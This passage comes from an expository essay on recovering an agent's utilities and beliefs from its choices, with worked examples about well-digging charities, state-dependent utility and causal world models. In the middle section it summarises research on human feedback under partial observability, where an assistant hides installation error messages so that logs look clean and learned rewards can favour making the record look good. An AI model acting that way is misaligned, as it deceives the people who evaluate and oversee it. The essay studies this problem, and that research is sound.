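Armstrong notes that his constructions aren't unique. Utility can vary among the worlds that share a history, as long as its average stays the same. The posterior matrix describes this freedom. A reward can also move from one step to another if a later step offsets the change. The theorems therefore match behaviour without showing which description is right. They also apply only to agents who calculate expected values exactly, so they don't imply that the two descriptions are equally useful for building an agent. Armstrong suggests using a utility function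 if we know which outcomes are ideal, and rewards if we know which moves are best at each point.

### Values that fail unnoticed

In a later review of *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth describes someone who pays to have their name etched on a plaque and carried out of the solar system on a spacecraft. If a technician removes the plaque just before launch, the customer may never find out, but they would have been upset to learn of it, and it seems natural to say they didn't get what they wanted. Wentworth came to this example through research on incentives in firms, where nobody can be blamed for a mistake if nobody can tell afterwards who made it.

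The averaging argument applies to this customer too. A different customer might value only the receipt, in proportion to how likely it makes the engraving, and would choose the same firm at the same price. If the technician removes both plaques, only the first customer loses something, but both go on behaving in the same way. Anyone who holds that the first customer is worse off must accept that two people can make all the same choices and observations while only one of them has what she wants.

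The essay also discusses people whom the agent will never meet. She can care about their happiness even if her choices don't significantly affect them, and even if she never thinks about them. Suppose her utility is a sum with one term per person, and a decision affects only the third term. She can choose by comparing its values under each option, without working out the other terms. Her choice therefore doesn't reveal what the other terms are, or whether there are any.

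How hard she tries to help distant strangers, for example by voting or giving to charity, can provide evidence about people she might be able to influence, although even then a desire for the right kind of history would affect the analyst's data in the same way. It can't provide evidence about people who are already dead.

The analyst could avoid the averaging if the donor could accurately rank whole worlds, and lotteries over them, instead of policies. But she can't take in a whole world. *The Pointers Problem* describes a hypothetical AI system that shows someone pictures from different worlds and asks which is better. One world has a genocide under way that the pictures don't show, so the person ranks it as highly as the others. If the person ranks worlds low only when the pictures include mass graves, the system may conclude that they want genocides kept out of the news. The person's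 answers depend on what they can infer from the pictures, just as the donor's choices depend on what she can infer from reports.

### Looking inside the donor

The first and third donors behave alike, but the first may work out how likely the village is to have water while the third looks up each pair of programme and report in a table. A theorist who regards utilities as mental states can accept the averaging argument and reply that choices are only one kind of evidence of them. Some desires never affect what a person does or says, because she always stops herself from acting on them, but they are presumably still in her brain.

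This reply is right if the third donor uses a table. Suppose an investigator could directly lower each donor's confidence in A's drillers, without giving her any new observation. The first donor would value giving to A less, whereas the third donor's table would stay the same. But the third donor might instead recalculate the value of each history from the chance that the well works, as we did above. Lowering that chance would then change her valuations too. The investigator would find both donors using the same estimate in the same calculation, and would still have to decide whether each donor values the well or the history.

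*Locality of goals* addresses this question with an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A simple thermostat's control mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so we have little reason to say its goal is about heat. If we add a camera, a location sensor and some ability to reason, the mechanism fits fewer other uses. Dennett thinks a rich enough system has only one plausible interpretation in practice, though never in principle.

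One commenter on the essay doubts that any goal is about the environment, since a system can check only its inputs, outputs and internal state. This objection seems to confuse what a system can check with what it wants. For example, the plaque's owner can check only a receipt, but that doesn't mean she wants the receipt itself.

Even if the investigator finds an estimate in the donor's head that rises and falls with the evidence about wells, someone must still work out what it is an estimate of. Wentworth calls this the *pointers problem*, which is to determine which things in the environment, or in somebody else's world model, correspond to the latent variables in the agent's model, and what that correspondence means. The problem seems solvable for the well, because other people can recognise a working well. But a person may also want ghosts to be happy. Her utility then depends on a variable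 in her own model that matches nothing in the world, and a more accurate model may not contain it.

A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* considers the question important but not very new, and proposes a partial answer. The agent has a fixed, coarse model of the world and assigns utility to its states. She also considers many detailed hypotheses, each with a rule that maps its states to those of the coarse model. The donor's coarse model might contain only working and failed wells. Her hypotheses could disagree about pumps and groundwater, as long as each specifies when a well counts as working. She can then care about wells while being wrong about almost everything to do with how they work. The reviewer leaves open what such an agent can be sure of learning if two hypotheses fit all her observations.

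Others doubt that there is a definite fact to find. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points out that tests of a system's internals depend on what its internal states mean, and that these tests, like tests of behaviour, assume that someone can list the possible goals. It concludes that calling a system goal-directed only indicates how well a formal model fits it. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* goes further and treats having a preference as an interpretation we choose for some purpose, rather than a fact about the world. Humans instinctively interpret one another in similar ways, which makes these interpretations feel like facts.

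But if the interpretation depends on the purpose, the choice between the first and third donors still matters. Suppose that after the donor's death, her trustee discovers that A has started to dig dry wells and send good reports about them. If she cared about wells, he should stop giving to A. If she valued a good report from A at 0.923, whatever happened in the village, he should keep giving. Her choices fit both instructions because she never saw this evidence.

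## Checking when utility over worlds can be recovered

The trustee can't infer his instructions from the donor's choices, because several worlds share each history and the analyst has let the donor's utility depend on anything in those worlds. If the analyst can narrow each history to a single world, or limit what the donor's utility depends on, the donor's choices may determine her utility.

The analyst first works out the induced utilities from the donor's choices, then uses them to recover a utility over worlds. A ranking of policies isn't enough for the first step, because it doesn't determine the constants attached to observations she can't control. Suppose she also ranks lotteries over complete histories. For example, she might say whether she would rather have given to B and received a bad report, or have a coin toss decide between two other histories. These choices are hypothetical,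 since no donor picks her own report, but they give the analyst every induced utility up to a common scale and zero point. If the analyst still knows her world model, the success of the second step depends on how much she learns from each history, what her utility may depend on, and whether anyone can observe her choices under different beliefs.

### Histories that leave only one world

Suppose the village is across the road from the donor's house, so she always sees whether the well works. There are now ten complete histories, one for each of the ten worlds. Each row of the posterior matrix contains a single 1, and the induced utility of each history is the utility of the one world that fits it. The analyst can therefore recover her utility over worlds, up to the choice of scale and zero point.

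The analyst can fully recover the donor's utility over worlds in this model and still not know whether she values working wells or the sight of them. No well in the model works without her seeing it, so either value gives the same utility over worlds. The analyst therefore can't tell what she would want for a village she never sees.

The check also fails for almost any realistic list of worlds, because a single history is compatible with countless arrangements of groundwater, pumps and villagers. The analyst can ignore the differences between these arrangements only by assuming that her utility doesn't depend on them.

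### Utilities that depend on a few features

Suppose the analyst assumes that the donor cares only about whether the well gives water all year, runs dry every summer, or fails. This gives three types of world, with utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃. Two worlds of the same type have the same utility, whichever programme she funded and whatever report she received.

A good report leaves her with probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) for the three types, and a bad report with (0, 0, 1). The induced utilities are 0.5u₁ + 0.5u₂ and u₃. If we add 1 to u₁ and subtract 1 from u₂, both stay the same, so the analyst can't tell whether she minds a well running dry in summer or even prefers it.

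Now suppose that some good reports come with a photograph of the pump, which changes her probabilities to (0.7, 0.3, 0).

| What she receives | Year-round | Dry in summer | Failed | Induced utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good report | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Bad report | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Good report with photograph | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.91 |

The values 0.85 and 0 only fix the unit and the zero of the scale, so 0.91 is the only measurement. The photograph raises the induced utility by 0.2(u₁ − u₂) = 0.06, so u₁ − u₂ = 0.3. Since u₁ and u₂ average 0.85, they are 1 and 0.7. These match the figures from the standard gamble, although nobody offered her a well of a known type.

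In general, recovery depends on the *rank* of the table of probabilities, which is the largest number of rows you can pick so that none is a weighted sum of the others. With three types, the analyst needs a rank of three. Extra histories don't always raise the rank. For example, a vague report that left her with (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) wouldn't, because that row is halfway between the rows for a good and a bad report.

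The same test works for other restrictions. Let M be the full posterior matrix and V the class of utilities the analyst allows. Suppose V contains every constant utility and every weighted sum of its own members. Then the utility can be recovered up to scale and zero exactly when the only d in V with Md = 0 is zero. To prove that this condition is sufficient, suppose u and v are in V and their induced utilities differ only in scale and zero, so Mu = aMv + b. Each row of M sums to one, so averaging leaves a constant unchanged, and d = u − av − b satisfies Md = 0. V also contains d, so d must be zero and u = av + b. Conversely, if V contains a nonzero d with Md = 0, then u and u + d have the same induced utilities, but they differ by more than scale and zero unless the donor is indifferent between all histories.

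Passing the test doesn't guarantee a good estimate. An error of 0.01 in the 0.91 changes the estimate of u₁ − u₂ by 0.05. If the photograph had moved her only to (0.51, 0.49, 0), the same error would change the estimate by 1, which is the whole difference in utility between a failed well and a year-round one.

We can apply the test to programmes A, B and C, with only two types, "works" and "fails". In the five complete histories, the well has a 92.3%, 36.4%, 60%, 20% and 30% chance of working. The induced utilities must lie on a straight line when plotted against these chances, so any two of them determine the donor's utility and the other three can show that the analyst is wrong. If the induced utility of "B, good report" were 0.7 instead of 0.6, and the others were unchanged, no utility that depends only on the well would fit.

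But the donor who cares only about programme-and-report pairs also passes, since her five numbers lie exactly on that line. Only the restriction excludes her, so an analyst needs an independent reason to rule out utilities that depend on histories before reporting that "her choices show she cares about wells".

### People who judge what they only partly see

The same algebra appears in research on training AI systems from human feedback. A person compares two records of what a system did, and developers use many such comparisons to estimate which behaviour she values. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, ask what happens when she sees only part of each record. They put her beliefs in a matrix, with a row for each thing she might see and a column for each sequence of states that might have produced it. This is a posterior matrix, except that her beliefs may be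 wrong. They assume that the analyst knows the matrix and that the person's choices follow the standard formula for noisy choice, applied to the average value of the sequences she thinks possible, weighted by her beliefs.

They assume that the value of a sequence is the sum of the rewards for its states, possibly with later rewards discounted. They prove that her choices determine these values up to a constant and an *ambiguity*, which consists of every function that is a sum of this kind and averages to zero under her beliefs. If she sees everything, no ambiguity remains.

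Recovery fails in one of the paper's two small examples. In that example, a software assistant installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a toolkit for programming graphics cards, and can add a command that hides error messages. If the installation succeeds, the log looks the same with or without the command, so the choices of a person who sees only the log reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. The analyst can make the value of success with the command as high as desired, lower the value of success without it to compensate, and still fit every choice.

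In the other example, the assistant may install the NumPy package. By default it logs only errors, so an empty log may mean that it succeeded or never tried. Her beliefs again leave one way to change the values of whole sequences without affecting her choices. But no assignment of rewards to separate states could produce that change, so the restriction rules it out and the analyst recovers the values.

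Lang and colleagues also prove that when no ambiguity remains, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the values. The size of the errors in the values depends on how close the beliefs come to leaving an ambiguity, much as in the example of the uninformative photograph.

Nobody has beliefs about every possible sequence of states, though, and an analyst could hardly write them all down. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes each sequence by the degree to which it has certain features, and the person gives each feature a weight. The true value of a sequence is the weighted sum of the features it has, while the person's rating applies the same weights to the features she *believes* it has. The analyst knows the actual features, the believed features and the ratings, and has to find the true values.

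One of their examples concerns a child, Alice, who rates four stories:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 have the same two features in different proportions, so their ratings together give a weight of 2 for a non-linear plot and −1 for moral lessons. The other ratings then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. Without story 3, the analyst would know nothing about the weight of scariness. But if the analyst already knew that the weights of scariness and moral lessons are equal and opposite for every child, the other three stories would be enough.

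In general, let E be the matrix that turns weights into ratings, Λ the matrix that turns weights into true values, and V the set of weights the analyst allows. The remaining ambiguity is

Λ(ker E ∩ V),

where ker E contains every set of weights for which all the ratings are zero. In other words, the analyst finds all the permitted changes to the weights that leave the ratings alone, and then asks what these changes do to the true values. If they do nothing, Lang and Forré call the model of the person's beliefs *complete*. A complete model can leave some weights unknown. For example, the weight of a feature that never occurs makes no difference to any true value.

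The model can be complete even if the evaluator's beliefs are wrong. For example, someone might rate blocks of code and miss the only security flaw in the set. Her ratings would be the same whether she hated such flaws or loved them, and a system trained on the wrong guess might write flawed code on purpose. If the set also included a block with a flaw she does notice, the model would become complete. She would still miss the original flaw, but the model would be complete because the analyst knows she missed it and doesn't count her good rating as approval. The model is complete if the true features of every course of events are a weighted sum of feature lists she has believed in.

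As a practical rule, the analyst should include cases in which the person can recognise each kind of flaw. The method is demanding because the analyst must also know which flaws the person saw.

Lang and Forré relax this last demand. A second belief model *covers* the true one if, for any weights the true model allows, it has some weights that give the same ratings and the same true values. Its features can be quite different from hers. If the covering model is complete, any of its permitted weights that fit her ratings also give the correct true values, so the analyst doesn't need the true model. However, a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and may leave more.

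They illustrate this with a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. An evaluator looks at the grid from below, so she can't tell the upper row from the lower, but she sees when the hand presses. She doesn't care which way up the scene is. An analyst who tracks every position separately can cover her model by requiring the same reward for arrangements that are rotations or reflections of each other. If the analyst also assumes that only pressing can earn a reward, the resulting model is complete. Without the symmetry requirement, the analyst's model still covers hers but is no longer complete, because it allows a reward of 1 for pressing in one arrangement and −1 for pressing in its mirror image, and these cancel in everything she sees.

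Some models that fit the truth are not useful, however. A model with a single feature, "goodness", can always reproduce a person's actual ratings and true values, but the analyst would already have to know the true values to write it down. Lang and Forré acknowledge that the approach is useful only if a belief model is easier to specify than the values themselves. They suggest building the belief model from the internal representations of large AI models, a proposal they call preliminary.

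Their main results also use numerical ratings, whereas choices determine ratings only up to an added constant. An appendix extends the theory to choices by requiring that the total strength of all features be the same in every case and that equal weights on all features be allowed. The unknown constant in the ratings then only adds a constant to the true values, which doesn't change the preferences. Probabilities of world types meet the first requirement because they sum to one.

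### The same utility under different beliefs

An analyst who doesn't want to restrict utility to a few features has another option, which is to vary the donor's beliefs. Take the history "gave to B, received a good report". In the original table it leaves a 0.6 chance that the well works, and its induced utility is 0.6. Suppose the analyst could also observe her choices if she had always believed that B's wells work only one time in seven. The same history would then leave a 0.2 chance. If its induced utility is now 0.2, and the worlds in which the well works and fails are worth x and y, then

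0.6x + 0.4y = 0.6 and 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.2.

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0. The worlds are complete, including the report, so the analyst hasn't had to assume that only the well matters.

The method also distinguishes donors who made identical choices before the change in beliefs. A donor who values this history at a fixed 0.6 still does so afterwards, and the equations then give both worlds a utility of 0.6. The donor who would rather the well had failed, and values failure at 1.5 after a good report from B, now has an induced utility of 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2.

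The two measurements must use the same scale. Choices under each set of beliefs determine induced utilities only up to their own unit and zero, so an analyst might record the second measurement as 0.4 instead of 0.2. The equations would then give x = 0.8 and y = 0.3. To prevent this, the analyst needs two histories, one better than the other, whose values don't depend on the beliefs in question. For example, the donor might sometimes visit the village. Seeing a working well or a failed one leaves only one possible world, whatever she believed beforehand, so the analyst can set these two histories at 1 and 0 in both measurements. The solution x = 1 and y = 0 then means that whether the well works matters to her exactly as much when she never sees it as when she does.

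The method needs the agent to have a different *prior*, meaning different probabilities from the start, with no trace of the change in anything she observes. The analyst can't achieve this by showing her evidence, because evidence, like the inspector's warning, becomes part of her history, and her utility may treat worlds with and without it differently. Each warning therefore adds one equation but two new unknowns, so the analyst never has as many equations as unknowns.

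Such a change is hard to arrange with people. The analyst could compare two donors who grew up with different beliefs, but would have to assume that their utilities are the same. It would be easier with a planning program that takes its probabilities as a separate input, since the analyst could run it twice with different probabilities. Even then, the analyst assumes that the utility stays fixed when the probabilities change. An agent that recalculates the value of each history from its current chance of a working well would give the same 0.6 and 0.2 as a donor who cares about the well.

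Unless the analyst also restricts what the utility may depend on, recovering it requires as many priors as there are worlds consistent with the history, and the posteriors must be linearly independent. Two priors were enough here because the history left two worlds, but a thousand worlds would require a thousand priors.

### Rewards the agent cannot perceive

Unobserved facts cause problems for the agent as well as the analyst. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy (2019) studies agents that try to learn how to achieve something they can't directly perceive. An example is a woman in Dominica who gives money to prevent malaria in Africa. Kosoy asks when such an agent can learn to do well rather than when an observer can infer its goals, but the answer suggests another restriction on utility.

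Kosoy shows that learning can be impossible even when no mistake is permanent. For example, suppose one of two new programmes digs a working well every year and the other digs a dry one. A donor gives to one of them each year, thinks each is equally likely to be the good one, and gets the same report whatever happens. She cannot find out which is which by experimenting, so no policy does well in both cases.

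As Kosoy notes, valuing each history at its expected reward leaves each policy's expected utility unchanged. But it can change the agent's *regret*, which is how much worse it does than an agent that knew from the start how the world works. Researchers often judge a learner by its regret. In this example, a donor who knew the good programme would gain a well every year, while this donor can expect half a well, so her regret is half a well a year. If we instead value her histories at their expected reward, every year is worth 0.5 whatever anyone knows, and she has no regret.

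To exclude hopeless cases, Kosoy defines the state of the environment by the probability of every future observation under every course of action. An *instrumental* reward function is continuous, depends only on this state, and gives a random mixture of two states the weighted average of their rewards. Kosoy proves that these are exactly the reward functions that could be estimated correctly on average by some experiment that is certain to end.

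The agent doesn't have to run the experiment often. Kosoy imagines a machine that wants paperclips inside a closed box. It can shape scrap metal with levers while the shutter is closed, but opening the shutter to look ruins the metal. So the machine has to keep the shutter closed most of the time and value paperclips it can't see. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, by Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, also drops the usual assumption that an agent can always observe its reward.

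An instrumental utility cannot represent hopes about the traveller who died centuries ago, unless he left something to find. It also cannot represent the preferences of the donor who values programme-and-report pairs for their own sake, at least if no record of them survives, because her utility depends on what has happened and not on what anyone could still find out. Kosoy also notes the familiar problem that, if rewards can depend on the history, every policy is optimal for some reward function.

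The restriction doesn't guarantee recovery. A visit in August might distinguish a year-round well from one that runs dry, but if the donor never considers such a visit, her histories can leave the two equally likely. The analyst then has the same problem as in the first two rows of the table, and would have to add policies under which she visits and assume that she values a well the same whether or not she visits it.

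It also excludes some sensible goals. Kosoy's example is a robot bodyguard that must block a bullet with its body. If the robot observes nothing after its destruction, every state after that has the same observable consequences and so the same reward, whether or not the person it was guarding lives. A donor who leaves money in her will to build wells has the same problem. Kosoy considers letting the agent go on observing as a "ghost" that can't act, but calls this fragile.

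### Recognising a failed recovery

If none of these conditions holds, the analyst's method will usually still return a utility, and it may fit the observed choices perfectly. For the donor who received only plain good and bad reports, the utilities (1, 0.7, 0), (0.7, 1, 0) and (0.85, 0.85, 0) for year-round, summer-dry and failed wells all give a good report a value of 0.85 and a bad one 0. Further choices of the same kind won't distinguish these utilities, because all three predict the same ones.

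The three utilities give different rankings once the reports change. Suppose the programme starts to measure water levels, and a new kind of report leaves a 0.1 chance of a year-round well and a 0.9 chance of a summer-dry one. The new report's expected utility is 0.73 under the first utility, so she would prefer the old good report. It is 0.97 under the second, so she would prefer the new one, and 0.85 under the third, so she would be indifferent.

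Lang and colleagues found something similar in their experiments. They simulated a person with known beliefs, fitted rewards to her exact choice probabilities, and computed the best policy for those rewards. In four versions of the two installation examples, ignoring her limited view led to a wrong policy every time. Taking it into account gave the right policy in three. In the fourth, the assistant still hid its error messages, although the rewards were fitted with a correct model of her beliefs. One of the three successes also had an ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute it to luck. They also construct a case in which some rewards that fit all the choices lead to worse behaviour than making the record look good.

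These are toy problems with a simulated person, but they suggest a check to run before relying on an estimate. The analyst can look for changes to the estimate that leave every induced utility the same, and see whether making them alters the decision at hand. If it does, more data of the same kind would not help, and the analyst needs a new kind of observation or a defensible restriction.

The test also applies to the donor who values wells and the donor who values programme-and-report pairs. Both are indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability 0.4 and C otherwise. Now suppose that A's reports are always good and that the donors' world model included this from the start. A's wells still work 80% of the time, so the balance point stays at 0.4 for the donor who values wells. The other donor is now certain that choosing A leads to the history she values at 0.923, so her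 balance point falls to 0.32.

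## Separating utility from beliefs and from planning mistakes

The analyst can tell these two donors apart only because the analyst knows what they believe about A's wells and reports. If the analyst also has to infer beliefs, even a simple bet becomes ambiguous.

Suppose a charity offers the donor bets on this year's rains, with any winnings going to the village. She is indifferent between a bet that pays $100 if the rains are good and one that pays $100 if they fail. She may think the two outcomes are equally likely and value the money equally in both. Or she may think good rains are four times as likely as failed rains, but value the money four times as much if the rains fail.

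| Version | Rains | Probability | Utility of $100 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Good | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| First | Failed | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | Good | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Second | Failed | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Her choices among such bets depend only on the last column, which is the same in both versions.

### Why only the product matters

When the same consequence is worth different amounts in different states, economists call the utility *state-dependent*. The expected utility of an act is then the sum, over all states s, of p(s) × u(f(s), s), where f(s) is what the act yields in state s. If we replace p with any other probabilities p′ that give every state some chance, and multiply the utilities in each state s by p(s)/p′(s), every term in the sum keeps its value, so the ranking of acts doesn't change. In the table, the multipliers are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.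 *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) uses this formula to show that even a complete ranking of acts doesn't determine beliefs.

Savage's theorem yields a single probability function because it uses the version in which a consequence is worth the same in every state, which here is the first. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, objects that this is a convention that no choice could refute. The donor's choices can violate Savage's axioms, for example if she wants the village to have money in good years but not in droughts. But if her choices satisfy the axioms, the analyst learns only that some state-independent utility fits them, and it may not be hers.

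We can also accept the ambiguity. *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space* (Wakker and Zank, 1999) drops Savage's fourth postulate but keeps the sure-thing principle. For sums of money, it represents preferences without separating probability from utility. If the donor learns that some states are impossible, the analyst can still predict her choices by leaving out the terms for those states.

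Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter to Savage. In his example, a man's wife is ill and may die. He loves her, and money would mean less to him without her. He may therefore prefer a bet that pays if she lives over a bet on some other event that he thinks is equally likely, and Savage's method would then overstate his confidence in her recovery. In his reply, quoted by Tsakas, Savage admitted that the problem was serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Savage could have described the consequences more finely, for example as "$100 and a living wife", but his theory would then lose its constant acts, as it does when the consequences are complete worlds.

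Tsakas adds figures to a version in which the husband is paralysed and may recover within a year. His wife is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. With the policy, she is $10,000 worse off if he recovers and $90,000 better off if he doesn't. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must give his recovery a probability of 0.9. But if a dollar is worth three times as much to her when he recovers, because she can spend it with him, her probability r satisfies 3 × 10,000 × r = 90,000 × (1 − r), so r = 0.75.

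Some theorists reply that we needn't choose between the versions, because they predict the same choices among acts. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, answers that people often want to know someone's beliefs for reasons other than predicting that person's choices. For example, an investor who asks a property expert about future house prices wants help deciding what to buy and doesn't care what the expert will buy.

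The trustee has a similar reason to want to know the donor's utilities. Suppose a reliable forecast puts the chance of a drought at 0.3, and he has to choose one of the two $100 bets on her behalf. In the first version, the bet on good rains has an expected utility of 0.7 and the bet on a drought 0.3. In the second version, the expected utilities are about 0.44 and 0.75, so he should choose the bet on a drought.

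### Data that separate beliefs from utilities

Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed asking people what they would choose under stated probabilities. The analyst might ask the donor to suppose that good and failed rains are equally likely. Suppose she would then be indifferent between $400 in a good year and $100 in a drought. If $400 is worth four times as much to her as $100 in the same year, money is worth four times as much to her in a drought as in a good year. Under her own probabilities, she is indifferent between $100 in a good year and $100 in a drought, so she must think a drought has a probability of 0.2.

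This method relies on hypothetical choices, because she has to set aside what she believes about the rains and predict what she would do if she believed something else. The analyst also has to assume that her utilities would stay the same. Tsakas considers such methods cumbersome, including related ones in which she compares acts given different events.

Jacques Drèze looked at cases in which people can change the odds. The donor can pay an engineer to service A's pump, which makes the well more likely to keep working. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the village gets $1,000 if the well works or $1,000 if it fails. If she had no influence over the well, she wouldn't mind whether the toss came before or after it was determined whether the well works. If she can influence it, she may want to know the result of the toss first, because it affects whether the service is worth paying for.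 Anscombe and Aumann assume that people are indifferent to this timing, but Drèze dropped the assumption and treated a preference for knowing early as a sign that people believe they can influence the state.

Karni notes that Drèze doesn't specify how they exert this influence. Tsakas points out that the method applies only to states that are still undecided. The donor may be unsure whether a well dug last year struck water, but nothing she does now can change whether it did.

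Karni's own theory describes the influence explicitly. A person chooses a plan that specifies an action and a bet for every signal she might receive, and for the case where she receives none. For example, someone might choose a diet (the action) and a health insurance policy (the bet) after seeing the result of a cholesterol test. The bet's payments depend on an *effect*, such as the person's later state of health, which the action can make more or less likely.

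The theory relies on *constant utility bets*, whose payments exactly make up for the difference between one effect and another. Someone who holds such a bet doesn't care which effect occurs, so she judges actions only by their direct advantages and disadvantages, and news about the effect doesn't change which action she prefers. The analyst can therefore discover these bets from her choices, whereas Savage assumes that a consequence has the same utility in every state.

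Suppose the donor would normally pay to have the pump serviced, but wouldn't under either of two bets. In the first, the village gets $300 if the well fails and nothing if it works. In the second, it gets $400 if the well fails and $200 if it works. If both are constant utility bets, switching from the first to the second must be worth the same to her whether the well works or fails. An extra $200 when it works is therefore worth as much to her as an extra $100 when it fails.

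Now suppose she is indifferent between an extra $50 for the village if the well works and an extra $100 if it fails. Let p be her probability that the well works. If the value of the money is proportional to the sum in each case, but each dollar is worth twice as much to her if the well fails, then 50p = 200(1 − p), so p = 0.8. An analyst who assumed that a dollar was worth the same to her in both cases would solve 50p = 100(1 − p) and conclude that p was only 0.67.

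Karni's axioms make the person's probabilities for effects and signals unique for each action. But the analyst needs the person's ranking of all plans, and must assume that the value of money given an effect doesn't depend on the person's action or the signal. Some payment must also be able to make up for the worse effect, and there may be no such payment for the man whose wife may die.

Tsakas's method, *identification by proxy*, needs only choices among bets, but the bets must be on a larger set of states. Suppose the paralysed husband is in a drug trial without knowing it. His wife knows that he has an equal chance of getting the drug or a placebo, but not which he got. She cares a great deal whether he recovers, but given that he has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he had. The analyst can therefore offer her bets on the treatment that pay only if he recovers. She values a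 dollar equally whichever of these bets wins, so her choices among them reveal how likely she thinks it is that he got the placebo, given that he recovers. Her choices among bets that pay only if he remains paralysed reveal the corresponding probability for that case.

Suppose these probabilities are 0.25 and 0.5625. If r is her overall probability that he recovers, then

0.25r + 0.5625(1 − r) = 0.5,

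so r = 0.2. The probability that he got the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing by the 0.5 chance of a placebo gives 0.1, which is her probability that he recovers without the drug. This is what she believed before anyone mentioned a trial.

The method fails if she thinks the drug is useless, because both conditional probabilities are then 0.5 and any r solves the equation. It also fails if the drug has side effects she cares about. If there is no trial, the analyst can tell her about a doctor's favourable prognosis and add that the doctor has a 50% chance of being a charlatan who guesses at random. Tsakas compares the proxy to an instrumental variable in econometrics. The analyst still needs an assumption that choices can't test, but can look for a proxy that makes the assumption plausible.

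In the wells example, an unreliable report is an obvious proxy. But to use it, the analyst must assume that, given whether the well works, the donor doesn't care whether the report was reliable. This may be false if the donor values programme-and-report pairs for their own sake. Someone must also check the well to settle the bets.

Tsakas argues that once the analyst has the wife's beliefs and utilities, it also makes sense to say that she prefers her husband to recover. This step needs a further assumption, because adding a constant to the utility of every outcome in which he recovers doesn't change her ranking of bets, as with the rains that the donor couldn't control. The proxy can show that money is worth more to her if he recovers, but only her willingness to make his recovery more likely can show that she wants it. Drèze and Karni use choices of this kind, so their data reveal more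 about what people want but are harder to collect.

### Inferring the world model from a known utility

If the analyst knows the utility, choices can instead reveal the world model. Levine gives the example of a doctor who wants only to cure her patients. The old treatment cures each patient with probability 0.3. The new one cures with an unknown probability q if the patient has a hidden factor, and never otherwise. An experimenter sets the probability that a patient has the factor and tells the doctor this probability. She switches to the new treatment when it rises to 0.4. The treatments must be equally good at this point, so 0.4q = 0.3, which gives q = 0.75.

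Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, apply this trick repeatedly to recover a whole causal model. This is a graph that shows which variables directly influence which others, together with the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. They make four main assumptions:

- The analyst knows the agent's utility function and which variables there are.
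- The agent's decision doesn't affect any variable through which it could affect utility. As in Savage's theory, we can meet this condition in the example by treating whether the patient *would* respond to each treatment as settled beforehand.
- No single decision is best whatever the probabilities of the variables.
- The agent responds well to every *local intervention*, which changes a variable's value by a fixed rule or hides an observation from the agent, and to every random mixture of these. It knows which change has occurred.

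Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent's regret is always zero, meaning no other policy would do better, its policies determine the exact causal graph and joint probabilities of all the variables that influence utility. The exceptions require an exact coincidence, such as a variable that affects how widely utility varies but not its average.

If regret is at most δ, the error in each recovered probability is at most γ(δ), where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. Some weak causal links may then go undetected. Richens and Everitt also prove that, conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can achieve low regret.

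The model also covers hidden variables, because the agent must respond well to changes in them even if it never observes them. But few agents could pass this test. A doctor who moved between wards would have to cope with every possible change in her patients' diseases and symptoms, without trial and error. Richens and Everitt expect that the result also holds when decisions affect the environment. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on this case, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

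*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the agent's goals instead of its environment. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities don't change over time. The agent can observe every state and reach any state from any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

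For example, suppose a robot can press a pump's starter button. We tell it to achieve either of two goals, and its first action commits it to one. The first goal is that the pump starts on at most k of the next 100 presses, and the second is that it starts on more than k. If the pump starts 80% of the time, a perfect robot chooses the second goal when k is well below 80 and the first when k is well above 80. The value of k at which the robot switches therefore reveals the probability that a press starts the pump.

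Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the estimate. Richens and colleagues prove that, for n > 1,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With P = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.063 for n = 101 and at most 0.032 for n = 401. Even an agent that usually fails reveals an accurate model if n is large enough. When n is large and δ is small, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. Rare events are harder to learn about. If P is 0.001, the bound for n = 101 and δ = 0.2 is 0.005, which is five times P itself.

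Agents that pursue only goals for the next step reveal much less. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can usefully bound the environment's probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if the agent is optimal. For example, suppose someone tells the donor to get a working well, and she gives to A. We can infer that A's wells are at least as likely to work as B's or C's, but they could still have any probability of working.

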